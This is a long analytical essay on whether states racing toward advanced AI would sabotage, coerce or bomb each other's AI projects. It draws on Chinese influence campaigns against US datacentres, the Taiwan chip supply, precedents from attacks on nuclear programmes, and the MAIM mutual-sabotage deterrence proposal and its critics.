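A leader might hope to deter sabotage by threatening to damage the saboteur's AI projects in return. Mueller doubts that this would be enough, because a state that is losing the race might willingly accept damage to its own projects if the leader lost more. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, sabotage sets it back five months, and its retaliation sets the lagging state back two. Both are worse off, but the gap has fallen to three months. A lagging state that feared the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage might consider that a good result. Mueller therefore expects that the leader would have to threaten more harm than a matching attack would do, although the lagging state may doubt that the leader would risk carrying out such a threat.

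Sabotage that sets both states back makes sense for the lagging state only if the leader loses more. If each loses three months, the gap stays the same, and an equal loss of equipment can leave the lagging state worse off. If the leader has 100 units of computing power and its rival has 40, the leader has 2.5 times as much. If each then loses 20, the leader has four times as much. The leader may also recover sooner. An American company can order replacement chips, but American export controls make that hard for a Chinese company.

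The reasoning also assumes a race between only two states. A third state that stayed out of the sabotage could overtake the lagging state while both rivals repaired the damage. The lagging state also accepts a sure loss to prevent a decisive advantage that the leader might never have gained. If AI's main benefits come from using it widely, as much of Beijing's public policy assumes, losing two months of progress to set the Americans back five does little for China's own economy.

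### Foreign campaigns against American datacentres

A rival could also try to slow American AI without damaging anything, by persuading Americans to object to datacentres and so making them harder to build. There is good evidence that people linked to China have tried this, but much less evidence that they have had any effect. Americans also have plenty of their own reasons to object.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the best-documented attempt. In June, OpenAI reported that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Posing as Americans, the operators used ChatGPT to write comments and make images that blamed datacentres for higher electricity bills. Fake accounts posted these on X next to links to genuine news stories.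 The campaign, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", attracted little authentic engagement, and OpenAI found no evidence that it spread meaningfully beyond the operation's own activity.

A second campaign falsely claimed that hackers had obtained ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI compares it to earlier attacks on companies in the rare earths industry, where China dominates the market. In 2022 a Chinese network used fake accounts to denigrate Lynas Rare Earths over a processing plant the company planned to build in Texas. This precedent makes it more plausible that Chinese operators would target an American industry for strategic reasons.

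X reported a further campaign in August. According to *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026), X had identified 200,000 accounts from a suspected Chinese operation, but only about 200 of them were posting on American AI and energy policy. OpenAI and X's owner, Elon Musk, both depend on new datacentres and might benefit if the public associated the opposition with China. That makes OpenAI's admission that the campaign had little effect more believable.

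Alethea, an American company that tracks online threats, found Russian, Chinese and Iranian media outlets and social media accounts amplifying criticism of datacentres. In *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, Richards (2026) accepts that the posts are real but notes that nearly all of them repeat or repackage the work of American journalists and researchers, often for readers outside the United States. Alethea told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact".

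Local opposition to new datacentres is widespread. In 2025 it blocked or delayed dozens of projects representing more than $150 billion in potential investment, according to Data Center Watch figures reported by The Next Web (2026). A University of Pennsylvania survey in August 2026 found that 61 percent of Americans opposed new datacentres in their area, up 12 percentage points from a survey in February and March. A third of Republicans and about 60 percent of Democrats told YouGov that new datacentres were bad for the country. A few hundred accounts with few readers seem unlikely to have produced opposition on this scale.

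Some politicians and investors have nevertheless claimed that foreign influence is much larger. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum blamed "foreign-sourced dark money" for some of the opposition, but Brumfiel (*The theory taking the rich by storm*, 2026) found little direct evidence for such claims. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a huge datacentre planned in Utah, called protest organisers proxies for the Chinese government and said the evidence was irrefutable. He later admitted he had none and now faces a defamation lawsuit.

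In June, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee claimed "strong evidence" of campaigns against data centers linked to China, according to E&E News' *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition*. Their letter to the FBI relied on reports from Power The Future, which campaigns for fossil fuels, and the Bitcoin Policy Institute, according to TechRadar. It also cited an estimate that opposition had delayed or obstructed $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia, but that figure doesn't measure the effect of foreign involvement. In a more careful letter, Senator Cotton's office asked for an investigation of Chinese influence while accepting that Americans have valid concerns about energy costs and natural resources.

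Such claims can harm people who have no connection with China. Klippenstein (2026) reports in *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents* that in September the Justice Department warned that people must notify the government or risk prosecution if their public activities, including demonstrations, further a foreign power's goals. A resident who objects to a higher electricity bill may want to stop a datacentre that Beijing also wants stopped, but for entirely different reasons.

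Funding for activist groups may matter more than fake accounts. In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, Masley (2026) describes a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party who funds fringe American activist groups. Some of these groups have recently paid more attention to datacentres and helped block them in one or two places. Masley still considers the overall evidence of Chinese influence weak. The funding would be state sabotage only if Beijing had directed it, and a donor who shares the Party's views may fund such groups without being told to.

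## Open coercion and armed attack

A state that turns from hidden sabotage to open threats or force can no longer deny what it is doing, but it can aim for larger effects and attach a demand. It may use the same missiles or blockade to coerce the leader into stopping, or to attack and destroy what the leader has, whatever the leader is willing to promise.

A threat works only if the leader expects to do better by giving in. Suppose finishing its next AI model is worth 3 to the leader, and a strike would do it harm worth 10. The leader should stop if it thinks the chance of a strike is above 30 percent. If the model is worth 9, the chance has to be above 90 percent, and if it is worth 12, the leader should continue even if a strike is certain. So the belief that AI will bring a decisive strategic advantage makes a lagging state desperate, but it also makes a leader who shares it very hard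 to coerce.

Coercion also requires a way to check compliance, as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows. President Kennedy's advisers considered bombing the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but the air force could not promise to destroy them all. Kennedy chose a naval blockade and threatened to go further. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. American aircraft could photograph the missiles leaving. A lagging state that demanded an end to a training run would find it much harder to check whether the leader had complied, because a datacentre looks much the same from above whether it is training a new model or serving customers.

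A leader that took a threat seriously could also move its work to other sites and strengthen its defences, so a state that had already decided to attack would have good reason to do so without warning.

### Taiwan and the supply of chips

A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war. China could interrupt the chip supply by blockading Taiwan, which imports nearly all its fuel and could not run its chip factories for long without it. A blockade would be a form of coercion, because China could lift it in return for concessions. An invasion that wrecked the factories would leave no chip supply to bargain over. Even if China captured the factories intact, it might struggle to run them without foreign equipment, materials and engineers.

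A blockade would hold American companies back slowly, because they would keep the chips they already had. Its effect on the race would depend partly on whether China could buy Taiwan's chips before the blockade. Suppose the leader has 300 units of computing power and adds 100 a year, 90 of them from Taiwan, while its rival has 60 and adds 40 a year, half of them from Taiwan. After three years, the leader would have 3.3 times as much computing power as its rival. If Taiwan's factories stopped at the start, that ratio would fall only modestly, to 2.75.

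If export controls had already stopped the rival from buying Taiwan's chips, the leader would have five times the rival's computing power after three years with the factories running. If the factories stopped, it would again have 2.75 times as much. The controls increase the leader's advantage, but they also give the rival more to gain from closing the factories and leave it no Taiwanese chips to lose.

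The organisers of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the politics of AI, seem to reason similarly. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 players, including former government officials and AI researchers. About an hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. This was the moderator's judgement about how China would react, not something the players discovered through the game.

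The risk of war with the United States would probably matter more to Beijing than the ratio of chips. Washington has long avoided saying for certain whether it would fight for Taiwan. A blockade might leave Washington to decide whether to fire first, which could suit China. Some historians argue that German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, so that Russia would get the blame. But a blockade would also keep armed ships and aircraft from both sides close together for weeks, and a collision or a nervous captain could start a war that neither government had chosen. It would disrupt China's own trade as well, so China would be risking a great deal if its main aim were to slow American AI.

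### Controls on minerals

China can apply pressure with much less danger by restricting exports of minerals. It dominates the mining and especially the processing of rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets and many electronic components. In April 2025, during a trade dispute, China began requiring licences to export seven of them. Within weeks, magnet shortages had interrupted production at some car factories in the United States and Europe.

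In October 2025 China announced much wider export controls. They covered some goods made abroad with Chinese materials, and officials were to review case by case any exports for advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses. President Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. At the end of the month he met Xi Jinping in South Korea, and China suspended the new controls for a year. The United States suspended a recent rule that extended its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by firms on its blacklist.

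This was successful coercion between two nuclear powers, and neither side moved any troops. But China's aim was limited, and Washington could reverse its own rule with little loss. A demand that American companies stop developing their best models would have been far harder to accept. Before the two leaders met again in Beijing in May 2026, an analysis summarised by Think Tank Weekly predicted that China's hold on critical minerals would give it the advantage. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, the leaders discussed AI there and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, a much smaller step than an American promise to slow down.

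Mineral controls would also take time to affect AI. Companies hold stockpiles, chips need only small amounts of most of these materials, and a shortage might do its damage indirectly, by delaying the makers of chipmaking machines. Controls also become less effective once used, because buyers look for other suppliers. After China interrupted rare-earth exports to Japan during a dispute in 2010, Japan reduced its dependence on China from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over the following decade. New mines and processing plants take years to build, so controls could still hurt the United States if China used them before the alternatives were ready.

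### Strikes on datacentres and power

Destroying a datacentre removes computing power that the leader already has, so the effect is immediate. How long it lasts depends on how much the attacker destroys and how fast the leader is growing. If a leader spreads its computing power evenly over 20 sites and doubles it every year, destroying three sites would remove 15 percent of it. At the same rate of growth, the leader would recover in about three months. The attacker would have to destroy ten sites to set it back a year. An attack could do more harm if only one or two sites were large enough for the most demanding training runs.

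Attacking the power supply would usually cause a shorter delay, and some datacentres generate their own power. But a developer that lost several large transformers might have to wait more than a year for replacements. An attack on the public grid would also cut power to homes and hospitals, which would put the leader's government under far more pressure to retaliate than the loss of a company's chips would.

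A Chinese attack on American datacentres would carry a further danger because most of them are thousands of kilometres from China. If China fired long-range missiles at them, American officers might not know until the missiles landed whether they carried nuclear warheads, and the president would have only minutes to decide how to respond. An attack from much closer, or from inside the country, would avoid that misunderstanding but would still be an act of war.

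### The Gulf strikes of March 2026

Iran has already shown that a state can knock out commercial datacentres by force. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three datacentres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The company said drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and a nearby strike damaged the third, in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the Uptime Institute, which studies datacentre reliability, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider.

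The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and in some places water from the fire-suppression systems caused more damage. Kahn (2026) reports that the outages affected banking and payments. AWS at first expected to need at least a day to restore service in the Emirates, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, but then warned that recovery would be "prolonged". Services were still disrupted on March 11, ten days after the attack.

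AWS divides its datacentres in each region into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. The attack put two of the three zones in the Emirates out of action at once. Having more than one site can protect an AI company against a fire or power cut at one of them, but it may not protect against an enemy that chooses to hit several together.

The attack shows how fragile datacentres are in wartime, but it is weak evidence about a race between the United States and China, because Iran was already at war. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* reports that Iran was firing drones and missiles at several Gulf states in response to American and Israeli strikes that had killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the day before. Iran therefore did not have to decide whether slowing another country's AI was worth starting a war. Its Revolutionary Guard said it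 had targeted the Bahrain site because the American military used it, which is an ordinary wartime reason. Iran was also attacking nearby countries that have no nuclear weapons.

### Attacks between nuclear powers

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". Training an AI model kills nobody, and a political leader would have to persuade generals, allies and the public that bombing datacentres was worth the risk of nuclear retaliation. They accept that a government might take that risk to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, as Kennedy's did over Cuba. They think this is especially likely if the rival's AI is clearly going through an intelligence explosion, in which each system quickly builds a better one.

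The Cuban missile crisis is better evidence that a lagging state would try coercion than that it would attack. Kennedy accepted some risk of nuclear war, but he rejected an air strike and gave Khrushchev time to back down. The threat was also easier to recognise than an AI breakthrough would be, since everyone involved knew what a nuclear missile could do.

Nuclear weapons have not prevented every attack on the states that own them. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, but in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India bombed targets in Pakistan. The two countries then attacked each other's air bases before agreeing to a ceasefire three days after the first strikes. However, India presented its first strikes as limited punishment for terrorism, and Pakistan could respond without believing that its survival was in danger. An attack large enough to set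 American AI back by a year would be much harder to present as limited, particularly if American leaders believed that AI would decide the future balance of power.

### Burdette and Demelash on the risk of war

The most detailed study of this question is by Burdette and Demelash, two researchers at RAND. They ask what would have to be true for the race to AGI to lead to a preventive attack. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes their four main variables in his newsletter (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*):

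- the kind of shift in the balance of power that a state expects
- how well the available preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable, including conflict in the form of excessive demands once the rival is stronger

The first three resemble the conditions of the bargaining model, in which a state attacks only if it expects a large, fast and lasting decline that it could stop by force with acceptable losses. The fourth matters because a state may expect to become much weaker and still see no reason to fight. Britain accepted American predominance in the twentieth century partly because it did not expect the United States to attack it. A Chinese government that expected the United States to make demands only about trade and technology would have less to fear from American AGI than one that expected the United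 States to try to overthrow it.

Burdette and Demelash think attacks are most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The danger is greater still if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for the first state. Slow adoption of AI by armies and businesses would reduce the danger, because a state that was behind would have time to catch up. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because persuading officials that AGI will be immensely powerful may also make an attack more likely.

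Burdette and Demelash analyse three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. To attack, a state would have to believe both that AGI would leave it at the mercy of a deadly enemy and that it could prevent this by force without starting a general war. These beliefs are hard to hold together, because an enemy that hostile is unlikely to accept a major attack without a major response, and an attack small enough to avoid such a response would probably not stop AGI.

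*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* also finds that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This revised version of the paper compares preventive attacks, whereas the first version compared preventive wars. The change is useful because a state might bomb a few sites and hope that its rival would not escalate to war. Neither version presents the finding as a forecast that such an attack will happen.

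By contrast, Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) cites the developers of the game Intelligence Rising as reporting that governments in the game that see themselves falling behind sometimes turn to military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". Both can be true, since lagging states could sometimes attack even if leading states did so more often. Players also lose nothing real when their country loses, so the game is better for exploring how a crisis might develop than for estimating how likely one is.

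### The leader as a possible attacker

The finding about monopolies means that the leading state may be the one to attack. A leader that already had AGI would have seen what the system could do, and could expect its own advantage to shrink as soon as a rival had AGI too. A lagging state would have had less information before anyone had built AGI, when it could only guess how far it would decline.

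The leader would probably also be the stronger side, with a better chance of finding and hitting its rival's datacentres. If the rival had fewer datacentres or could not easily replace the chips, an attack on it might cause a longer delay than the same attack on the leader would.

If the leader reaches AGI and wants to remain the only state with it, a follower six months behind is in most danger during those six months, when its own success is close and the leader has a reason to prevent it. The follower may overlook this danger because it expects to have whatever the leader has soon. If it does see the danger, it might hide its progress, which could lead the leader to attack on suspicion. It might also act before the leader reaches AGI. The leader could promise not to attack, but the follower could not enforce the promise after power had shifted.

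The leader still has strong reasons not to attack. Each attack would probably only delay its rival, so the leader would have to keep attacking to remain the only state with AGI. If each attack carried a 10 percent chance of nuclear war, five attacks would carry a 41 percent chance. Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence also applies to the follower, because even a state with AGI might be unable to find all its rival's nuclear weapons. The leader can stay ahead without force, for example by limiting chip sales or improving its own models faster.

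The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is a partial test. The United States expected the Soviet Union to build atomic bombs eventually, and some Americans called for an attack, but President Truman's government did not launch one. It had few bombs for most of that time, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response, and American intelligence expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. Unlike China today, the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

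### What happened to nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedent for a preventive attack on AI, because both involve destroying equipment to stop a rival from acquiring a powerful technology. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied when states attacked such programmes or considered doing so between 1941 and 2000. Three things made this more likely: earlier violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the state seeking the weapons, and widely divergent foreign policy interests. These findings suggest that attackers respond as much to who is acquiring a technology as to the technology itself, which fits Burdette and Demelash's fourth variable. The United States and China share some characteristics of past cases: they fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, and their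 interests diverge on Taiwan and much else.

**China, 1963–64.** The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China had built a bomb. In July 1963 President Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet Union might help or at least stand aside, but Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study later concluded that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power less than many officials feared, and that an attack would only delay the programme. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested its first bomb on October 16.

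American knowledge of the programme was also incomplete. Analysts had expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so an attack on the supposed plutonium plant might have missed the most important target. A government trying to stop a rival's AI could make a similar mistake, for instance by bombing the largest datacentre when the important work was happening in several smaller ones.

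The Soviet threat to China in 1969 is closer to the AI race because China by then had a small nuclear arsenal. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River in March, Soviet officials began hinting at an attack on China's nuclear sites. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack. Chinese leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing in October, and China agreed to border talks, which opened later that month.

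The threats helped bring China into negotiations, but it continued its nuclear programme and carried out two nuclear tests that September. Coercion therefore produced a limited concession on the border, which both sides could discuss, but apparently none on the technology China considered essential to its security. Over the next few years, China also drew closer to the United States, partly for protection against the Soviet Union.

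**Osirak, 1981.** On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Iraq did not rebuild it. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concludes that the raid had mixed results, although for years many people had cited it as proof that preventive attacks work. Before the attack, Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make nuclear weapons without firmly committing to do so. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein's government began a secret programme to build them. It had to enrich uranium instead of producing plutonium in a reactor, which was slower and more difficult, but by 1991 it was close to being able to make a bomb.

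The Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's nuclear programme. Without them, Israel's raid might have replaced a reactor that inspectors could visit with a hidden project. But Iraq still had no bomb ten years after the raid, and nobody knows how quickly it would have got one with the reactor. Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in 2007 had a clearer result, since Syria never rebuilt it and was soon in a civil war.

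Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined in on June 22. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. After the strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, which left outsiders knowing less about the programme than before. Inspectors could no longer check what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The campaign also did not settle the conflict, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026.

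*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) finds that bombing has sometimes delayed nuclear programmes. A one-year delay could matter far more in AI than it did in the slower nuclear competition, but AI developers could probably recover faster. Iraq could not copy its reactor, whereas a developer can store its weights and code in many places, and a rich country can buy new chips if the chip factories are still working.

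The record of attacks supports Burdette and Demelash's argument. In 1981, 2007 and 2025, a state with nuclear weapons attacked one without them, and Israel was protecting its position as the only nuclear power in the Middle East. States that were behind rarely tried to destroy a nuclear-armed rival's programme. Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, but it was already at war with an American-led coalition, and the missiles missed. None of the attacks that did serious damage was against a nuclear power. This is reassuring for the United States and China, but less so for a lagging state without nuclear weapons.

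Osirak also suggests how an attack on AI could defeat its own purpose. American AI is mostly commercial, with companies competing for customers as well as for AGI. Delaney expects the US government to take a more active role if China acts against American AI projects. If Beijing bombed their datacentres, Washington might move the most important work to secret, protected sites and pay for it as a military programme. China would then face a more determined rival whose progress towards AGI was harder to track.

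## Mutual sabotage as a form of deterrence

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They took the name from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which a state that attacks can expect to be destroyed in return.

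Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals have two reasons to sabotage a state that tries to become the only one with superintelligence. That state could use the superintelligence to dominate them, or it could lose control of it and endanger everybody. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that even the state's allies would have reason to fear a loss of control.

The idea of attacking datacentres to stop dangerous AI predates Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to enforce it by bombing a rogue datacentre. MAIM can begin without such an agreement because each state makes its own threats.

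### A prediction and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that MAIM already describes the situation of the leading AI powers. They are more cautious in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where they only "expect it will become the default regime". The cautious version is easier to defend. In April 2025, MIRI asked why, apart from export controls, there were no visible signs yet of states threatening or sabotaging each other's AI.

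To make the arrangement more stable, the proposers also recommend that states tell each other which AI projects they could not accept, build datacentres far from cities, and let rivals inspect them. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this would hold off a dangerous race for some years, until states had an arrangement they could verify more reliably.

Wildeford and Delaney complained in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the original paper left it unclear whether MAIM was a prediction or a recommendation. Delaney later concluded that it was both. The prediction and the recommendation need separate tests, because mutual sabotage could be likely and still end in disaster.

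### The ladder of sabotage

MAIM includes an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps that a state can take against a rival's project:

- espionage, to learn how far the rival has got
- covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run
- open cyberattacks on datacentres or their power supply
- physical attacks on datacentres, for instance with missiles
- wider hostilities, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI

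Starting with mild steps gives the rival a chance to back down before anyone fires a missile. According to MIRI, it also lets the attacker find out whether those steps were enough and, if not, show that it is serious. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state can use early sabotage to tell a rival it has gone too far when other communication has failed.

Most of these steps are deterrence by denial, which discourages a project by making it likely to fail. Wider hostilities are deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm beyond the loss of the project. MIRI notes that strategists often consider denial more stable, but that it may be too weak unless failure is almost certain. If sabotage could only delay a superintelligence project, a state might have to rely on wider hostilities, the most dangerous step.

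Better defences could have a similar effect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that if AI projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would remain, and they consider that situation dangerously unstable.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

A nuclear power deters attack by threatening to retaliate. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state disrupts its rival's AI project before it is completed, although the rival has not attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare such disruption to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

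In a nuclear standoff, well-protected weapons make a first strike less attractive. In the earlier example with possible destruction of 100, lowering the chance of disarming the enemy from one in two to one in ten raises the prize needed to justify a strike from 102 to 910, according to the formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. MAIM, by contrast, requires each state's project to remain vulnerable, because a saboteur with one chance in ten of stopping a project poses little threat to it.

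Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, considers Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) the reverse of Cold War deterrence. During the Cold War, peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to attack first.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. They think MAIM lacks four of them: a clear trigger for a response, a clear view of the threat, reliable attribution, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure whether it has the other three: forces that survive a first strike, retaliation that succeeds, and weapons that stay under human control.

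Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation. This is fair when the standard is having forces that can survive a first strike, since a saboteur does not have to wait for one. It is less convincing when the standard is knowing what should trigger an attack or being able to see the threat. A state that retaliates has usually seen the attack it is answering, but a state that acts in advance has to recognise a threat that has done no damage yet.

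### Delaney's estimate

In December 2025, Delaney broke the prediction into three premises and gave each a probability. The second and third probabilities assume that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to be almost totally disempowered if only the United States develops superintelligence | About 70% |
| China then acts, and delays American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
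| The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying them gives about 25 percent. Delaney expects Chinese awareness of advanced AI to grow, but thinks leaders in Beijing may find it psychologically and institutionally difficult to start such attacks. If China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan, attacks on American datacentres would seem less outlandish.

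Delaney treats the premises as "largely independent", but also says that the third affects the second, because China is less likely to act if it expects a harsh American response. Multiplying the probabilities is still correct, because each one already assumes the premises before it. However, it is difficult to estimate them with that dependence in mind.

For example, the United States might have a cautious government that would back down 90 percent of the time, or a defiant one that would do so 30 percent of the time. If the two are equally likely, the average is 60 percent. Suppose China can partly tell them apart and acts against 80 percent of cautious governments but only 40 percent of defiant ones. It still acts 60 percent of the time, but mostly against cautious governments. The United States then backs down in 70 percent of those cases, and the product rises to 29 percent.

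Another connection between the three estimates would lower their product. Evidence that convinced Beijing that superintelligence would be decisive would probably convince Washington too, and give it more reason to carry on. If that made the chance of Washington backing down only 40 percent, the product would be 17 percent. Ordinary errors in the estimates could matter even more. The product falls to 15 percent if all three estimates are ten percentage points too high, and rises to 39 percent if all three are ten points too low.

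The chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months is 42 percent, rather than the 25 percent Delaney gives, because the second premise already includes a six-month delay. The difference, about 17 percentage points, is the chance that China's attacks cause the delay and the United States does not back down, which is the outcome most likely to lead to a larger war.

The premises also leave out the case in which deterrence works best. If Washington expected effective attacks, it might never race for superintelligence, and China would have nothing to attack. Delaney mentions this possibility, but it would count as a failure of the second premise. The 25 percent figure is therefore a better estimate of successful coercion after an attack than of successful deterrence.

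### Watching a rival's progress

A state can stop a dangerous project in time only if it recognises one. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) doubts that either the United States or China could reliably recognise such a project. Chips and datacentres are easier to track than new algorithms, which may matter as much. The work is also spread across many laboratories and may advance in spurts.

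Arnold's main example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Its developers credited better algorithms for its low cost. In 2026, the United States accused DeepSeek of relying on distillation. The accusation weakens R1 as evidence about algorithms, but even if it is true, officials misjudged what a rival could do.

A state could overestimate or underestimate its rival's progress. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it is close to superintelligence. They might instead miss a powerful new design. China would also have a reason to make its progress look slower than it was to avoid sabotage.

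False alarms could outnumber real ones even if intelligence were good. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is close to superintelligence. If analysts raise the alarm 90 percent of the time when the rival is close and 10 percent of the time when it is not, about two-thirds of their alarms will be false. A government that believed it could not survive a missed warning might act on them anyway. Arnold fears that each side would also expect the other to reason this way, which would give both an incentive to strike first.

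Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence. They are partly right, since a frightened government could misread its rival with or without MAIM. But a policy of acting on warnings would turn more of those mistakes into attacks, so part of the objection still applies to MAIM. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

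The proposers' practical answer is inspection, which states could demand by threatening sabotage. MIRI considers this circular because the threat is meant to secure inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when to carry it out. The state could instead threaten something else its rival values, but that would be closer to blackmail. Espionage might provide enough information to begin with, so the plan is not completely circular. Even so, Barnett and Scher think a system based on threats of sabotage would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could disrupt it.

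### Red lines

A red line is an act or threshold that a state has said it will respond to. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that AI has a suitable one, because the leader could advance in small steps, none large enough to justify an attack. MIRI adds that AI abilities tend to improve together. A developer trying to build a better programming assistant may also get a system that is better at AI research, and can make that system more capable after training by connecting it to new tools.

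Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as a red line, and would consider sabotage justified if huge numbers of AI systems were designing their successors without human help. They also argue that deterrence does not need exact thresholds. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying precisely how destructive, and no rival has used a cyberattack to bring down the American power grid. Delaney similarly argues that the possibility of being shot down by a NATO country restrains Russian pilots, even though they cannot know exactly what would trigger it.

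These examples answer the demand for precision well, but in each of them other governments can see the act itself. A national blackout would be obvious, whereas a company could automate its research gradually and in private. If the share of research that still depended on people fell from a half to a twentieth, the maximum speed of research would rise from twice to 20 times its pace before automation. Outsiders might see nothing unusual on any particular day during that change.

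Governments could choose a red line that is easier to see. MIRI suggests limiting the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacentres. Such limits would apply well before superintelligence and leave more time for a response, but they would delay useful AI. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier red lines, so they disagree with MIRI more about where to start than about whether a workable line exists.

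### The time available

MIRI also objects that automated research might produce superintelligence before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja take the feared timescale to be days or weeks, and reply that in most projections it is months to years. If those projections are right, a rival would have some time, though perhaps not enough to use the ladder as intended.

Suppose automated research would take six months to produce superintelligence, and the rival needs two months to notice the research, one month to confirm it, and one month for each of the four steps from covert sabotage to wider hostilities. The rival would need seven months in total, so it would have to skip a step, which makes a violent response more likely, or act on weaker evidence. If automated research took a year, the rival could try all four steps with five months to spare. The reply therefore answers the objection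 only if progress is fairly slow or the rival notices it early.

Mazarr has the opposite doubt. In this view, superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment will offer complete dominance. Rivals would have plenty of time to attack but much less reason to. A threat of sabotage makes most sense if AI progress is fast enough to frighten a rival but still leaves time to interrupt it.

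### Why a leader might carry on regardless

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also argue that a believable threat might not persuade the leader to stop. The leader would lose its project whether it stopped or was successfully attacked, so it might as well continue and hope that the attack fails.

Whether the objection holds depends on what the rival wants the leader to give up. Suppose finishing a superintelligence is worth 10 to the leader and costs another 2, while the same datacentres provide ordinary AI services worth 3. If the leader carries on, sabotage has a 70 percent chance of destroying the value of both, so carrying on has an expected value of 0.3 × 13 − 2, or 1.9. That is better than shutting down all its AI, which would leave the leader with nothing. But if the rival demands only an end to automated research, the leader keeps the 3 and does better by stopping.

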